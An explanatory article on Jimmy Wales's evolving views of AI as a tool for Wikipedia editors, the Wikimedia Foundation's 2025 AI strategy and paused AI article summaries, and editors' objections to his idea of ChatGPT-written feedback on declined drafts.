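# Jimmy Wales on AI as a tool for Wikipedia editors, and the 2025 dispute over ChatGPT feedback on drafts

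## Who decides how AI is used on Wikipedia, and what does Jimmy Wales want it to do?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and anyone may edit. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger founded it in January 2001. By its 25th anniversary, it had more than 65 million articles in about 300 languages and some 250,000 volunteer editors, according to Newsday (2026). In Thoma's interview *Jimmy Wales* (2026), published in Fortune in August, Wales estimated that 60,000 to 80,000 people edit regularly and around 5,000 do most of the work.

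In early 2023, a few months after the chatbot ChatGPT was released, Wales was still open to the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day write Wikipedia articles, but tests of the technology put him off. His position has changed little since late that year. He thinks AI should help Wikipedia's volunteers but should not, as things stand, write the encyclopedia. Many editors agree that AI should not write articles, but they also distrust using it to help volunteers. The disagreement intensified in July 2025, when Wales suggested that a chatbot could explain to newcomers why reviewers had declined their draft articles. Editors replied that his example of ChatGPT's feedback was full of mistakes, as 404 Media reported in *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI*.

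### Editors, the Foundation and Wales

Editors decide by consensus what the articles contain and which rules govern them. Someone proposes a rule on a public page, other editors argue for and against it, and the rule takes effect if the arguments for it are stronger. A bare majority is not enough. Each language edition has its own editors and rules. Wales told Thoma that some of the smaller editions still have no written policy on neutrality.

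The Wikimedia Foundation is the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. Its staff of about 650 run the servers, build the software and raise the money, but do not write the articles. Even Larry Sanger, who left the project long ago and now criticizes it, acknowledges that the Foundation's executives and trustees "rarely exercise any real control" over content. He objects to the influential editors instead, most of whom work under pseudonyms.

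A Foundation tool called AutoModerator is a good example of this. Chris Albon, who directs machine learning at the Foundation, described it in a July 2026 panel at Wikimania, the yearly conference of Wikipedia's volunteers and staff (transcript on archive.tw, 2026). The Foundation supplies a model that estimates the probability that a new edit is vandalism, such as a string of swear words. The editors of each language edition choose a threshold, and the software automatically undoes any edit that scores above it. Albon recalled that the Turkish Wikipedia's threshold is about 0.985, so the tool acts only on near-certain cases. A lower threshold would undo more vandalism but also more good-faith edits, and the Foundation leaves that trade-off to the editors. This division of labor is harder to maintain when the software writes text for readers, a problem the Foundation met in its 2025 trial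 of AI-written summaries.

Wales sits on the Foundation's board of trustees, which gives him a say in the Foundation's plans but not the power to impose an editing rule. Editors decide questions such as whether AI may write articles. Wales can propose rules and try to persuade them, with a far bigger audience than any other editor has. When he tells a reporter what "we" would or would not allow, he is describing or predicting the editors' decision.

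### The terms of the argument

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. After the words "the capital of France is", the most likely next word is "Paris", because that sequence is common in the text developers train LLMs on. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on an LLM. LLMs do well on subjects that have been written about extensively, but when there is little text on a subject, the most likely-sounding continuation can be false and still be written in the same confident tone.

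A hallucination is a false or invented statement that an AI model presents as fact. Wales told Thoma that anyone would dismiss a claim that the singer Taylor Swift was the first person on Mars, but a made-up Swift album with a believable title might get through. He also described a new contributor to the German Wikipedia who was adding book references with ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books. The errors looked like typos until it became clear that the books did not exist. The newcomer had generated the references with an AI tool, without realizing that it could invent them, and apologized. Wales said the newcomer was not banned but would have been if they had carried on.

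Verifiability is the rule that readers must be able to check article content against a reliable published source. The German references failed it because they cited books that do not exist. A true statement also fails it if no reliable source supports it.

Notability is the test of whether a subject has enough independent coverage to merit its own article. Wales dislikes the word because it sounds like a verdict on a person's importance. He told Thoma that his mother is very important to him, but that does not qualify her for an article. Reliable, independent sources would need to have published enough about her for someone to write a responsible biography.

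Due weight, part of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, is the rule that an article represents views in proportion to their standing in reliable sources. When Wales talks about bias, he often asks who invented the airplane. Most English speakers say the Wright brothers, while many Brazilians say Alberto Santos-Dumont. Under due weight, an article gives each claim space according to its support in reliable sources, rather than dividing the space equally or following what the editor learned at school.

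An LLM can write fluent paragraphs that fail every one of these tests. Albon made a similar point at Wikimania, where he said that writing the text is "the very last step" for volunteers, after they have found sources, judged them and argued about them. He gave the example of an article on Russia in Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written rival to Wikipedia, that cited the Kremlin. He thought a volunteer would have spotted the problem immediately.

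### What Wales has said since 2023

Wales started out fairly open to AI authorship. On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, London's Evening Standard published an interview with him about whether AI would write Wikipedia. In passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Will Wikipedia Be Written by AI?* (2023), he said the day when someone could ask ChatGPT for an entry on the Empire State Building was "still a way away", but closer than he would have thought two years earlier. He also estimated, in remarks reported by New Atlas, that tripling the number of entries with AI would add no more than £1,000 a year to running costs.

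The obstacle was hallucination, which Wales called "lying". ChatGPT had first answered him that no plane ever crashed into the Empire State Building, and then, after a correction and an apology, that a B-25 bomber had. The Decoder's *Wikipedia isn't yet ready to rely on AI for its text* mistakenly calls the second answer wrong as well. A B-25 did hit the building in 1945.

In that interview, Wales proposed a much narrower job for AI than writing. A suitably trained model would compare two Wikipedia articles and list statements in one that conflict with statements in the other. A person can do this only by reading both articles side by side and thinking it through. If software fed pairs of articles to the model automatically, editors would get hundreds of possible contradictions to look into. Wales also thought AI could find gaps by comparing Wikipedia with the rest of the world's knowledge,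 but he worried that it might reinforce Wikipedia's existing biases.

By November 2023 Wales had become critical of AI-written articles. He told the broadcaster Euronews Next that one ChatGPT had produced with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was "terrible", according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Founder Says ChatGPT-4 Is Terrible At Writing Wikipedia Articles*. He said it left a lot out, got things wrong "in a plausible way" and made up sources. At the Web Summit conference in Lisbon that month, he saw fairly limited uses for LLMs on Wikipedia, such as brainstorming ways to fill gaps, according to Axios' *Jimmy Wales* (2023). In the same appearance he warned against "really lazy alarmism" about the technology. He was still considering AI tools that would look for inaccuracies and contradictions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Wikipedia writing is "terrible" and a "mess"*.

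The hostile reception of his July 2025 suggestion did not discourage him either. That autumn he described his own experiment in BBC Science Focus' *How AI could soon be used by Wikipedia, according to its founder*. The article is undated, but it draws on his appearance on the magazine's podcast, Instant Genius, in the episode *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales on what AI and Elon Musk mean...* (2025), released on 27 October.

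In his experiment, Wales gave an AI tool a short Wikipedia entry and its supporting sources, and asked it to find information the entry was missing and statements the sources did not back up. "It turns out, it's pretty good at that," he said. This is an impression from private tinkering, not a measured result. Still, the user supplies the facts and the model only has to compare the entry with the sources, so it has much less opportunity to invent things, which is the worst weakness of an LLM. It can still misread the texts.

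In the same interview, Wales also suggested using AI to find bias. Only about 20 percent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, and those entries tend to be shorter and to focus more on family, relationships or appearance. He imagined an AI that "runs constantly over Wikipedia", looking for a specified type of bias and pointing editors to entries worth checking. He would not say "absolutely never" to AI drafting whole articles, but he said the latest models were "nowhere near good enough" by a Wikipedian's standards.

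In January 2026, Wales suggested that AI could also help editors fix dead links. When a web page that an article cites disappears, AI could scan the text around the broken link and search online for another source. "We don't have that yet," he told the Associated Press in an interview that Newsday carried. He also repeated that LLMs cannot write good reference material, and said the results get worse as the topic gets more obscure. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to use them to fill gaps in Wikipedia, since the topics it still lacks are mostly obscure.

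Wales spoke more firmly at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February. He said editors would not consider "for a second today" letting an AI just write articles, because "we know how bad they can be" (Gizmodo, *An unbothered Jimmy Wales calls Grokipedia a cartoon imitation of Wikipedia*). People go to Wikipedia, he said, for "human-vetted knowledge". Digital Watch's *Wikipedia in the AI era highlights essential human oversight* (2026) summarizes him as saying that AI tools may help contributors so long as people keep oversight and accountability. Within weeks, Wikipedia had a formal rule against using LLM-generated text to write or edit articles, with exceptions for copyediting one's own text and for help with translation (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026).

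Wales spoke to the news agency AFP in London on 22 June, in an interview that appears in TechCentral.ie's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026). He conceded that newer models hallucinate less, but said the problem remains "very, very bad". He said Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". But he thought AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could be useful for alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

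A month later, on 24 July, he sounded more hopeful when he spoke to Wikipedians on the Wikimania panel in Paris. He said that a small minority of editors have always run bots, which are programs that perform edits or other tasks automatically, and whose owners need the community's approval. He expects people to start using AI bots in the same way, "again subject to community approval". He also named the flood of "AI slop", careless machine-made text, as one of three challenges facing Wikipedia, but told the audience not to be so angry about it "that we can't see how we might use AI" productively.

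Wales also worried on that panel about newcomers. People used to come to Wikipedia to read an article and then become editors. Search engines now try to keep visitors on their own pages, so fewer people start that way, and Wales wants the community to "double down" on being kind to those who do. He did not mention declined drafts, but the same concern lay behind his suggestion a year earlier.

Thoma's interview, published on 16 August, is the latest of these statements, but in it Wales calls Wikipedia "almost 25 years" old, which suggests that the interview took place some months earlier. He expects AI to support more parts of the editing process in future, but says its error rate is still too high for final authorship.

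### Where he draws the line

Sorted by use, his statements come out as follows.

| Use of AI | Wales's view | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictions between articles | Accepts | People can do it only by slow side-by-side reading |
| Comparing an entry with its sources | Accepts | It did well in his own trials, and editors spend a lot of time on such maintenance |
| Looking for bias or gaps in coverage | Accepts | It could search constantly and point editors to entries worth a look |
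| Alerting editors to niche news | Accepts | Editors would otherwise miss it |
| Finding new sources for dead links | Accepts, once someone builds it | It would spare editors tedious work |
| Running AI bots | Accepts if the community approves | Approved bots have been "incredibly helpful" |
| Translating between languages | Hopeful, with care | Quality has improved dramatically, but worries about smaller languages are valid |
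| Editing articles directly | Rejects | Nobody can trust it enough |
| Writing articles | Rejects for now | It makes plausible errors and invents sources, above all on obscure topics |

Two of these rows seem to conflict. Wales ruled out direct editing in June but looked forward to AI bots in July, and many Wikipedia bots edit articles directly, including AutoModerator, which already reverts edits automatically. Wales most likely objects to an LLM adding or rewriting content on its own, but not to a bot with a narrow task that editors have examined and approved. This is a guess, because he did not say at Wikimania what the AI bots would do.

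In most of the uses Wales accepts, a person reviews what the AI produces. If the software flags a contradiction that isn't there, an editor loses a few minutes and readers never see the mistake, whereas an invented album that an LLM adds to an article reaches them as fact. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but checking false alarms still takes time. Hundreds of flagged contradictions would help if most were real. If most were not, the extra work would fall largely on the few thousand people who already do most of the work on Wikipedia. Wales has given no figures for false alarms.

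It is also unclear how long Wales intends to refuse AI authorship. Better models could remove his objection about error rates, and "not in the short run" suggests he knows it. His other reason, "human-vetted knowledge", would still apply if models rarely made mistakes, because an encyclopedia whose selling point is that people have checked it would still need people to check it, although they might then be checking text they had not written.

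## What did the Foundation plan for AI in 2025, and why did it pause its article summaries?

On 30 April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a strategy for its use of AI, written by Chris Albon and Leila Zia, who leads research there. Under the strategy, which is close to Wales's view, AI takes over chores and volunteers keep the work that needs judgment. Less than five weeks later, another Foundation team announced a trial that would put AI-written summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles. Editors hated the idea, and the Foundation paused the trial within two days, before it had begun.

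### A plan built around editors

The strategy covers three years. McKay, in *Wikipedia Says It Will Use AI to Empower Editors, Not Replace Them*, called it a notable departure from industry trends. The Foundation had long used AI to spot vandalism, translate articles and suggest edits, but Albon and Zia acknowledged that it had never made a concerted effort to improve editing with AI. They now proposed four areas for investment, which The Living Library reproduces from the announcement:

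- AI would automate tedious tasks for moderators and patrollers, the volunteers who check other people's edits.
- It would make information on Wikipedia easier to find, which would give editors more time to deliberate and reach consensus.
- It would translate and adapt articles on common topics, which would help editors share local perspectives and context.
- It would help the Foundation offer guided mentorship to many more newcomers.

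Wales's July suggestion about declined drafts would fall under the last of these.

According to Data Phoenix's *The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy focuses on supporting rather than replacing editors*, the Foundation also considered and rejected two other courses. One was to hold back from AI, which the Foundation feared would alienate users, make Wikipedia less relevant and overload editors, because anyone can now produce convincing text with little effort. The last reason is the most persuasive, because if the Foundation shuns AI, other people will still submit AI-written text, and the volunteers will have to check it without better tools.

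The Foundation also rejected investing mainly in using AI to generate knowledge, citing bias, hallucination, the large amount of hidden human labor behind AI text, and the risk of discouraging its existing volunteers.

Albon and Zia also argued that the Foundation should pay for better moderation before new content, because otherwise the content would overwhelm the editors who have to check it. Suppose editors can check 1,000 new paragraphs a day and an AI system writes 1,500. After a month, the encyclopedia would contain 15,000 unchecked paragraphs, and the backlog would keep growing however good the average paragraph was. Better checking tools would let editors check more paragraphs each day.

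This argument is about timing and does not permanently rule out AI-written content. Albon and Zia wrote that the balance "might well shift in time", as The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers* noted. In *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, Bjork-James (2026) also sees a matter of principle, since the Foundation is presenting Wikipedia as a stable, human-generated source amid growing misinformation. Better moderation tools would address only the practical concern.

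Under the strategy, the Foundation prefers open-source models, whose developers publish the code. Because money is limited, it will also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model but not necessarily everything used to make it. The Foundation can run either kind on its own servers. It has no plans for now to develop a large model of its own. According to TechSpot, its other principles include putting human agency ahead of full automation, being transparent, and taking particular care with Wikipedia's many languages.

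### How AutoModerator divides the work

AutoModerator, which undoes edits it rates as near-certain vandalism, falls under the first priority. Edits that score below the community's threshold stay up, and human patrollers handle them as usual.

At the threshold of about 0.985 that Albon recalled for the Turkish Wikipedia, the tool leaves a lot of probable vandalism alone. A hypothetical example shows why editors might want that. Suppose that in one week 200 edits score above 0.985 and another 300 score between 0.9 and 0.985, averaging 0.95, and that the scores are accurate, so 95 of every 100 edits scoring 0.95 are vandalism.

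With the threshold at 0.985, the software undoes 200 edits, at most three of them honest. If the editors lower it to 0.9, the software catches about 285 more acts of vandalism but also undoes about 15 more honest edits. If they raise it to 0.995, mistaken reverts almost disappear, but patrollers have more vandalism to clean up by hand.

Missed vandalism stays in the article until somebody notices it, while a mistaken revert removes the work of someone who meant well, quite possibly a newcomer making a first edit. A community with plenty of patrollers can set a high threshold for reverting, but one with few may accept more mistaken reverts.

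AutoModerator also never writes anything. At worst, it restores an earlier version of the article, which an editor can undo. At the Wikimania panel *State of Wikimedia and AI* (2026), Albon's example of the tedious work it saves was removing a Nazi flag from the page on cottagecore fashion.

### Where the article summaries came from

Simple Article Summaries grew out of one of several experiments that the Foundation's Web team ran between July and December 2024 to make Wikipedia easier for readers to browse and learn from. The team described the experiments in *Reading/Web/Content Discovery Experiments* on MediaWiki, the site where the Foundation documents its software.

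Many Wikipedia articles are long and written well above the average adult's reading level, according to the project page, MediaWiki's *Lecture/Web/Expériences de découverte de contenu/Résumés d'articles simples*. Volunteers already write simpler articles for the Simple English Wikipedia and for Txikipedia, a Basque equivalent, but such projects exist in only a few languages and require editors to rewrite existing articles. An AI model could produce a short, plain version of any article without that work.

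The team took the idea to Wikimania in August 2024. Editors at the session thought such features could improve learning on Wikipedia if the Foundation clearly marked what AI had done and gave editors some control. They didn't want much work up front, and most groups were content to edit or flag AI-generated text after it was published. This gave the team some reason to think editors would accept the idea, although the participants had chosen to attend a session on AI.

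It then planned three tests.

| Test | Who could see the summaries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usability study, October 2024 | Eight participants, who saw a summary of the introduction to the article on dopamine | They found it useful and easy to use |
| Browser extension, 4–17 December 2024 | Desktop readers of the English Wikipedia who had enabled the extension | They opened 8.09 percent of the summaries on offer (825 clicks from 10,198 page views), and 75.2 percent of 101 survey responses called them useful |
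| Mobile trial, planned for June 2025 | Ten percent of readers on the mobile website, if they opted in | The Foundation paused it before launch |

None of these tests measured whether the summaries were accurate. The target for the mobile trial was for readers to open more than 4 percent of the summaries, with no drop in page views or visit length. According to the project page, the eight people in the usability study had "a high level of trust" in the summary. The page on the wider experiments describes their trust as "appropriate". That would be true only if the summary was accurate, and editors soon found that the Foundation's sample on dopamine was inaccurate.

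For the mobile trial, the Foundation generated the summaries in advance with Aya, an open-weight model from Cohere. Each summary would appear at the top of its article in a closed box that readers could click to open. A label marked the text as "unverified". The team intended to change this to "verified" once an editor had checked the summary, but it had not yet built a way for editors to do so. It left editing for a later experiment.

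Accounts of who saw the summaries differ. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* describes a paused experiment "that showed users AI-generated summaries", and in some later accounts, editors shut the trial down after it launched. The December extension test did show summaries to readers, but the June trial never started. The ten percent in that trial would only have been offered the option, and would have had to opt in and then open each summary.

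### Why editors objected

The Web team announced the trial on 2 June on *Village pump (technical)*, a public page where Wikipedia editors discuss the site's software. It described the summaries as "machine-generated, but editor moderated". The first reply came two and a half hours later, and the first three replies were all "Yuck".

Longer objections followed. The most damaging came from an editor called Chipmunkdavis, who compared the Foundation's sample summary with the dopamine article and found that the article supported only one of the summary's five sentences. The summary linked dopamine to emotion and said it helps people focus, but neither claim was in the article's text. It also said that dopamine creates a sense of pleasure. The article describes that as the popular belief and explains that pharmacologists now think dopamine instead makes things seem worth pursuing.

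Chipmunkdavis's count is a little harsh, since the last sentence names two disorders that the article does mention. But the mistake about pleasure is serious, and it appeared in the example the Foundation had chosen to show people. This kind of mistake is typical of LLMs. The popular account of dopamine appears in writing far more often than the correction, so a model that predicts likely text can repeat it even when given the correct article.

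A better model might have reduced the problem without removing it. When another editor asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a one-paragraph summary of the same article, every point in the summary appeared in the article's introduction. But when the editor who wrote the article on Genghis Khan asked Gemini to summarize that article, the result had two inaccuracies in 162 words. These were single attempts, too few to estimate error rates reliably.

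Many editors also thought the summaries were redundant. A Wikipedia article already opens with a summary, called the lead, and the mobile site shows its first paragraph before almost anything else. In the World War II article, that paragraph is six sentences long, about the same length as the AI summaries. On disputed subjects, editors can argue for weeks about how much weight the lead should give each view, sometimes debating single words. The lead of the Donald Trump article reflects dozens of agreements reached this way. Under the Foundation's plan, an AI summary produced outside those discussions could have appeared above the lead.

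The summaries would also create more work. Editors were already spending hours removing AI-written text from new articles, and somebody would have to check each summary, then check it again whenever the article changed. An editor called Cryptic pointed to the short descriptions that Wikipedia attaches to its articles. Cryptic said an automated process had produced those sometime before March 2017, and volunteers were only now catching up with the corrections. The Foundation made matters worse by suggesting, in a survey sent to some editors alongside the announcement, that administrators might manage the summaries. Administrators are among the most overstretched volunteers.

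Editors also complained about the survey itself. They said that it gave them almost no way to reject the idea, and that the answer scale switched direction on the last page, so that some of them nearly voted for features they opposed. The reversed scale left the answers on that page close to useless. Some also called the survey secret because the Foundation had sent it only to a random sample. That complaint was weak because, as the editor WhatamIdoing pointed out, only about one registered editor in 500 ever posts at the village pumps, and a random sample is the proper way to learn what the rest think.

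Other editors worried about Wikipedia's reputation as a place where people still write the text. One predicted that thousands of people would hear about the summaries on social media and never learn that the test had ended. Nobody could check that in advance, but the fear is reasonable because many people can read about even a small trial.

### The case for the summaries

A minority defended the idea, or at least its aim. Femke, an editor, wrote that most of Wikipedia's technical articles are far too difficult for their readers, and that volunteers' quality reviews tend to make them harder. Femke was glad the Foundation was working on the problem and could accept AI summaries on important technical articles if editors approved each one first, but opposed the trial because it would have shown summaries that no editor had approved. Matma Rex argued that companies such as Google already summarize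 Wikipedia however they like, and that if Wikipedia had its own summaries, editors might at least be able to control how they looked and hide the worst mistakes.

TheDJ, another editor, found it troubling that Wikipedia could not run even a two-week experiment, and thought this was a bad sign for the project's long-term future. The concern has some merit, since the trial was short and labelled, and readers had to choose to take part. One opponent objected that readers had not consented and said an opt-in trial would be different, apparently unaware that this one was opt-in.

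But the trial would not have settled the main disagreement. Editors wanted to know whether the summaries were accurate, and the Foundation planned to measure how often people opened them, not how often they contained errors. In December, readers had already opened them at twice the target rate. Those readers had chosen to enable an extension, so a test on the mobile site would have shown how interested ordinary readers were.

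### The pause

The Foundation replied on 4 June, about 43 hours after its announcement. Olga Vasileva, the product manager, wrote that the team "could have done a better job introducing this idea" and should have opened the discussion at the village pump in March. Nobody had replied to an earlier post that the Foundation cited as discussion. She called the use of generative AI for readers "a serious set of decisions" and promised that the Foundation would not bring a summary feature to Wikipedia without a way for editors to moderate it. She also paused the launch. The survey ran into the next day because the team could not switch it off in time.

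Editors thanked her, but many immediately asked the Foundation to cancel the project instead. Others suggested ways to keep the goal but drop the AI text. An editor called Chaotic Enby proposed simple summaries written by volunteers. Sohom wanted a tool to highlight difficult language in an article's lead so that a person could rewrite it. Levivich suggested that an AI model should summarize an article, compare that summary with the existing lead and post the differences on the article's discussion page, where editors could use or ignore them. Wales described a similar comparison that autumn, between an entry and its sources.

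### Did the summaries fit the Foundation's own strategy?

In a narrow sense, the strategy did not apply to the summaries, because it was meant to help editors and the summaries were for readers. The Web team had also started work on them in 2024, months before Albon and Zia announced their priorities. The project still followed some of the strategy's principles, since the team used Aya, an open-weight model, and labeled its output as machine-made.

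However, it went against the main argument of Albon and Zia, who wanted better moderation before more content. The Web team had the content ready before it had designed any moderation, and it scheduled the trial and the survey about moderation for the same month. Two weeks of optional summaries would hardly have overwhelmed anyone, but the team hoped to expand the feature if the trial went well, and that could have created the backlog the strategy warned of.

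Editors would also have had very little control during the trial. With AutoModerator, they set the threshold and can reverse the software's actions, but they could not have corrected a wrong summary. Even Wikipedia's interface administrators, the volunteers who can change the site's display code, could not have switched the feature off, only added code to hide the box. When editors discussed this at the village pump, one recalled that the German Wikipedia had done much the same to another Foundation feature in 2014. The Foundation had responded with "superprotect", a lock that stopped even administrators from editing a page, and nobody seemed keen to repeat that episode.

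The summaries were a poor fit, most clearly because there was no way to edit them. A moderation system could fix that design fault, but many of the editors who objected would still not have been satisfied, because they did not want readers to see any AI-written text on Wikipedia. The strategy had not ruled out showing readers such text.

Vasileva's post did not cancel the project or give a date for restarting it. The argument over the summaries continued into the debate that led to the 2026 rule against AI-written article text, according to Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation*. At Wikimania in July 2026, a moderator asked Albon which investments the Wikimedia movement should stop making. Albon, who had co-written a three-year plan 15 months earlier, named large multi-year bets. He preferred lots of experiments and accepted that some would turn out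 to be "a terrible idea".

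## What did Wales suggest for declined drafts, and why did editors object?

In July 2025, a month after the Foundation paused its article summaries, Wales posted an idea on his user talk page, where editors leave him public messages. He wondered whether AI could write more helpful notes to newcomers when reviewers decline their draft articles. Unlike the summaries, these notes would not appear in articles. But the ChatGPT advice he gave as an example got Wikipedia's rules wrong. 404 Media took its headline from the complaint that his idea was the "antithesis of Wikipedia".

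### What happens to a newcomer's draft

Articles for Creation (AfC) is the process in which volunteers review draft articles, mostly from newcomers, before publication. The author writes the draft on a page outside the encyclopedia and submits it, and an experienced editor reviews it. *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) describes three steps in this review. The reviewer first looks for serious violations such as copied text, then decides whether the subject is suitable for an article, considering notability and verifiability, and finally checks whether the draft is neutral and reads like an encyclopedia.

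The reviewer records the decision with AFCH, a helper script that does the clerical work. There are three options, according to Samwalton9-WMF (2025), in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process*, an analysis by Foundation staff:

- Accepting the draft publishes it as an article.
- Declining it means that the reviewer found problems the author might be able to fix. The author can revise the draft and submit it again.
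- Rejecting it means that the subject is clearly unsuitable for Wikipedia. The author cannot resubmit.

When a reviewer declines a draft, AFCH adds a decline template, a prewritten message that gives the reason in very general terms. In May 2024, for example, a reviewer declined a biography that appears in *Drafts*, WikiProject Women in Red's list of declined drafts about women. AFCH logged two stock reasons: the draft was "improperly sourced" and its subject was "not yet shown to meet notability guidelines". From these, an author learns which tests the draft failed, but not which sources were at fault or what would have been good enough.

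Reviewers use stock messages because they have so many drafts to review. Authors made between 157 and 292 submissions a day over five days in about June 2024, according to the *Submissions* page of Wikipedia's WikiProject Articles for creation. In spring 2025, Wikipedia's *Pending AfC submissions* listed 2,494 drafts awaiting review. According to the project's *Backlog elimination drives* page, some authors had been waiting more than three months, so reviewers organized a month-long drive in June to cut the wait to less than one month. According to the Foundation's analysis, the backlog fell below 500 early that month and then began to grow again.

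Waits were much shorter when Schneider and colleagues studied AfC in 2013, with reviewers dealing with about two-thirds of submissions within a day. Even so, the researchers concluded that AfC made newcomers less productive, partly because it left most of the work of improving a draft to its author, who usually knew the rules least of anyone involved. Articles that newcomers published directly attracted more help from other editors than drafts did. Reviewers also had a reason to be strict, because other editors criticized them for accepting bad articles.

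In 2024, reviewers accepted only 12,209 drafts. Administrators deleted 104,986, most of them apparently because nobody had edited them for six months. Many of the deleted drafts had probably never reached a reviewer. In the 2013 data, newcomers never submitted 29 percent of their drafts.

Authors also seem to be resubmitting drafts more often. In a rough count by the Foundation's staff, monthly submissions in 2025 were about 23 percent above the earlier average, while the number of different drafts was up only about 13 percent. By those figures, authors submitted each draft about 9 percent more often than before. Some of the extra submissions may be from people who did not understand what the template required. If so, clearer feedback would help reviewers as well as newcomers.

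### Four identical answers in five years

A draft biography of Howard Ellis Cox Jr. caught Wales's attention. Four different reviewers had each declined it once over five years, all with identical template text, according to *The Signpost*'s *Single-page Edition* (2025), an issue of the newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write about the project. Cox is a real person, though some retellings describe him as fictional. *The Signpost* placed the draft among those on "borderline notable" topics.

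The four reviewers may well have been right. If the draft still lacked independent coverage of Cox, the same reason for declining it applied each time. But someone had tried to improve the draft between reviews, and they could not learn from the template whether the changes had helped or what was still missing.

Much of Wales's post is available in an extract from 404 Media's report, which the user brucethemoose copied to the online forum Lemmy. Wales wrote that the form letter "might as well be 'Computer says no'", a catchphrase from the British television comedy *Little Britain*. He acknowledged that a person had made the decision using AFCH. He called the decision a "rejection", although reviewers had only declined the draft and its author could still try again.

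Wales wanted to help but was "not sure what the rejection referred to specifically", so he asked ChatGPT for advice on the page and thought its answer was "pretty good". That made him wonder whether AFCH's developers could improve it so that a new editor "gets actual advice" instead of a generic template. He said that human-written notes would obviously be better, but that volunteers handling so many drafts could not reasonably have time to write them. He also called the existing templates helpful and thought an AI-written note "could be even more helpful".

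Wales suggested using AI only to write the explanation for why a draft was declined. Reviewers would still have made every decision about which drafts to publish, and the AI would not have written any part of an article.

However, ChatGPT had only the page, not the reviewers' reasoning, so the problems it identified might not be why they had declined the draft. For example, a reviewer who knows that two of the sources are advertisements may choose the notability template without mentioning them. A model given the same draft might rate those sources as good and flag the tone instead. The author would then fix the tone, wait for another review and get the same template again.

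### What ChatGPT got wrong

Wales had thought the answer about the Cox draft was pretty good, but editors found three kinds of mistake in it.

ChatGPT recommended Harvard Business School press releases as sources. Wikipedia's policies say that press releases are not independent, so they cannot help prove notability. Organizations issue press releases for publicity, and a release doesn't show that anyone else found the subject worth covering. Recommending them was the most harmful of the mistakes, because a newcomer who followed the advice could spend an evening adding press releases and be no closer to an article.

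The answer also confused notability, verifiability and due weight. One objection was that ChatGPT "has no idea what the difference between" such policies is. To a newcomer they may all sound like demands for better sources, but they call for different repairs:

| Rule | What the problem might be | What the author should do |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | The draft gives a job title with no source | Cite a reliable source for it, or remove it |
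| Notability | Every fact has a source, but they all come from the subject's employers | Find substantial independent coverage, or accept that there can be no article yet |
| Due weight | The draft gives one critic's opinion half the space | Cut the opinion down to match its standing in reliable sources |

An author who mistakes a notability problem for a verifiability problem will add more footnotes. If these cite more pages from the same employers, the draft will look better researched but still fail for the same reason. Rebalancing the opinions in it won't help either. The confusion also makes the advice about press releases more tempting, since a press release may be good enough to confirm a date or a job title, but it doesn't help establish notability.

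The third complaint was that ChatGPT suggested citing a source that was not in the draft. This is less clearly a mistake. If the source exists and is independent, finding it might be the most useful help a reviewer or chatbot could give the author. But the model may have invented it, as happened with the German Wikipedia's book references, and a newcomer may not think to check. An author might also think the draft already cited the source but formatted it incorrectly.

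Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025) overstates the complaint in its summary, which says that ChatGPT suggested "non-existent sources". The longer extract from 404 Media says only that the draft did not include the source, not that ChatGPT made it up.

Wales did not spot these problems before he posted the answer, though he has dealt with Wikipedia's rules for longer than almost anyone. A newcomer would have been much less likely to notice them. The advice was fluent and specific, so it looked more useful than the template, even where following it would have made things worse.

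### Would advice that is wrong 5 percent of the time do more harm than good?

One editor worried that if the advice was wrong "even 5% of the time", newcomers who believed it would learn "a skewed version of our policies" and might repeat the bad advice on other pages.

The editor chose 5 percent as a low, hypothetical error rate to argue that even a fairly accurate tool could do damage. How much damage depends on whether the rate applies to whole notes or to single statements. If one note in 20 contains a mistake, 19 authors out of 20 get sound advice. The result is much worse if one statement in 20 is wrong, because a note contains several statements. For example, if a note makes five statements and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent, so about 23 percent of notes contain at least one mistake. With ten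 statements per note, about 40 percent would.

The difference is substantial at AfC's volume. If authors submit 200 drafts a day and reviewers accept 16 percent of them, roughly the acceptance rate before a backlog drive in November 2023, reviewers decline 168 a day. If 5 percent of the notes on those drafts are wrong, about eight authors a day get bad advice. If each note contains five statements and 5 percent of statements are wrong, about 38 authors do.

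In practice the mistakes would be correlated. A model that confuses notability with verifiability will probably do so throughout a note, so fewer notes would contain mistakes, but those notes would contain more of them. The model would also tend to give many authors the same wrong advice, whereas human reviewers make different mistakes. If hundreds of newcomers learned from one tool that press releases prove notability, some would tell other newcomers, and experienced editors would have to keep correcting them. This makes the editor's concern about bad advice spreading more serious than the arithmetic suggests.

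The advice newcomers get now is also imperfect. The template may be accurate, but the author has to guess what to do about it and can guess wrong. The Cox draft received accurate templates for five years without becoming an acceptable article, although no advice can help if the independent coverage does not exist. AfC has a help desk, but a newcomer has to know about it and then wait for a volunteer to reply. Many will ask a chatbot, as Wales did, and may get the same bad advice without any editor seeing it.

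That last point supports Wales's suggestion less than it seems to. A newcomer who asks ChatGPT privately knows where the answer came from and may be a little suspicious of it. A note that AFCH posts on the draft would look like Wikipedia's own account of its rules, so the newcomer would have good reason to believe it. Labeling the note as AI-written would help a bit, but would also leave the newcomer wondering which parts to follow.

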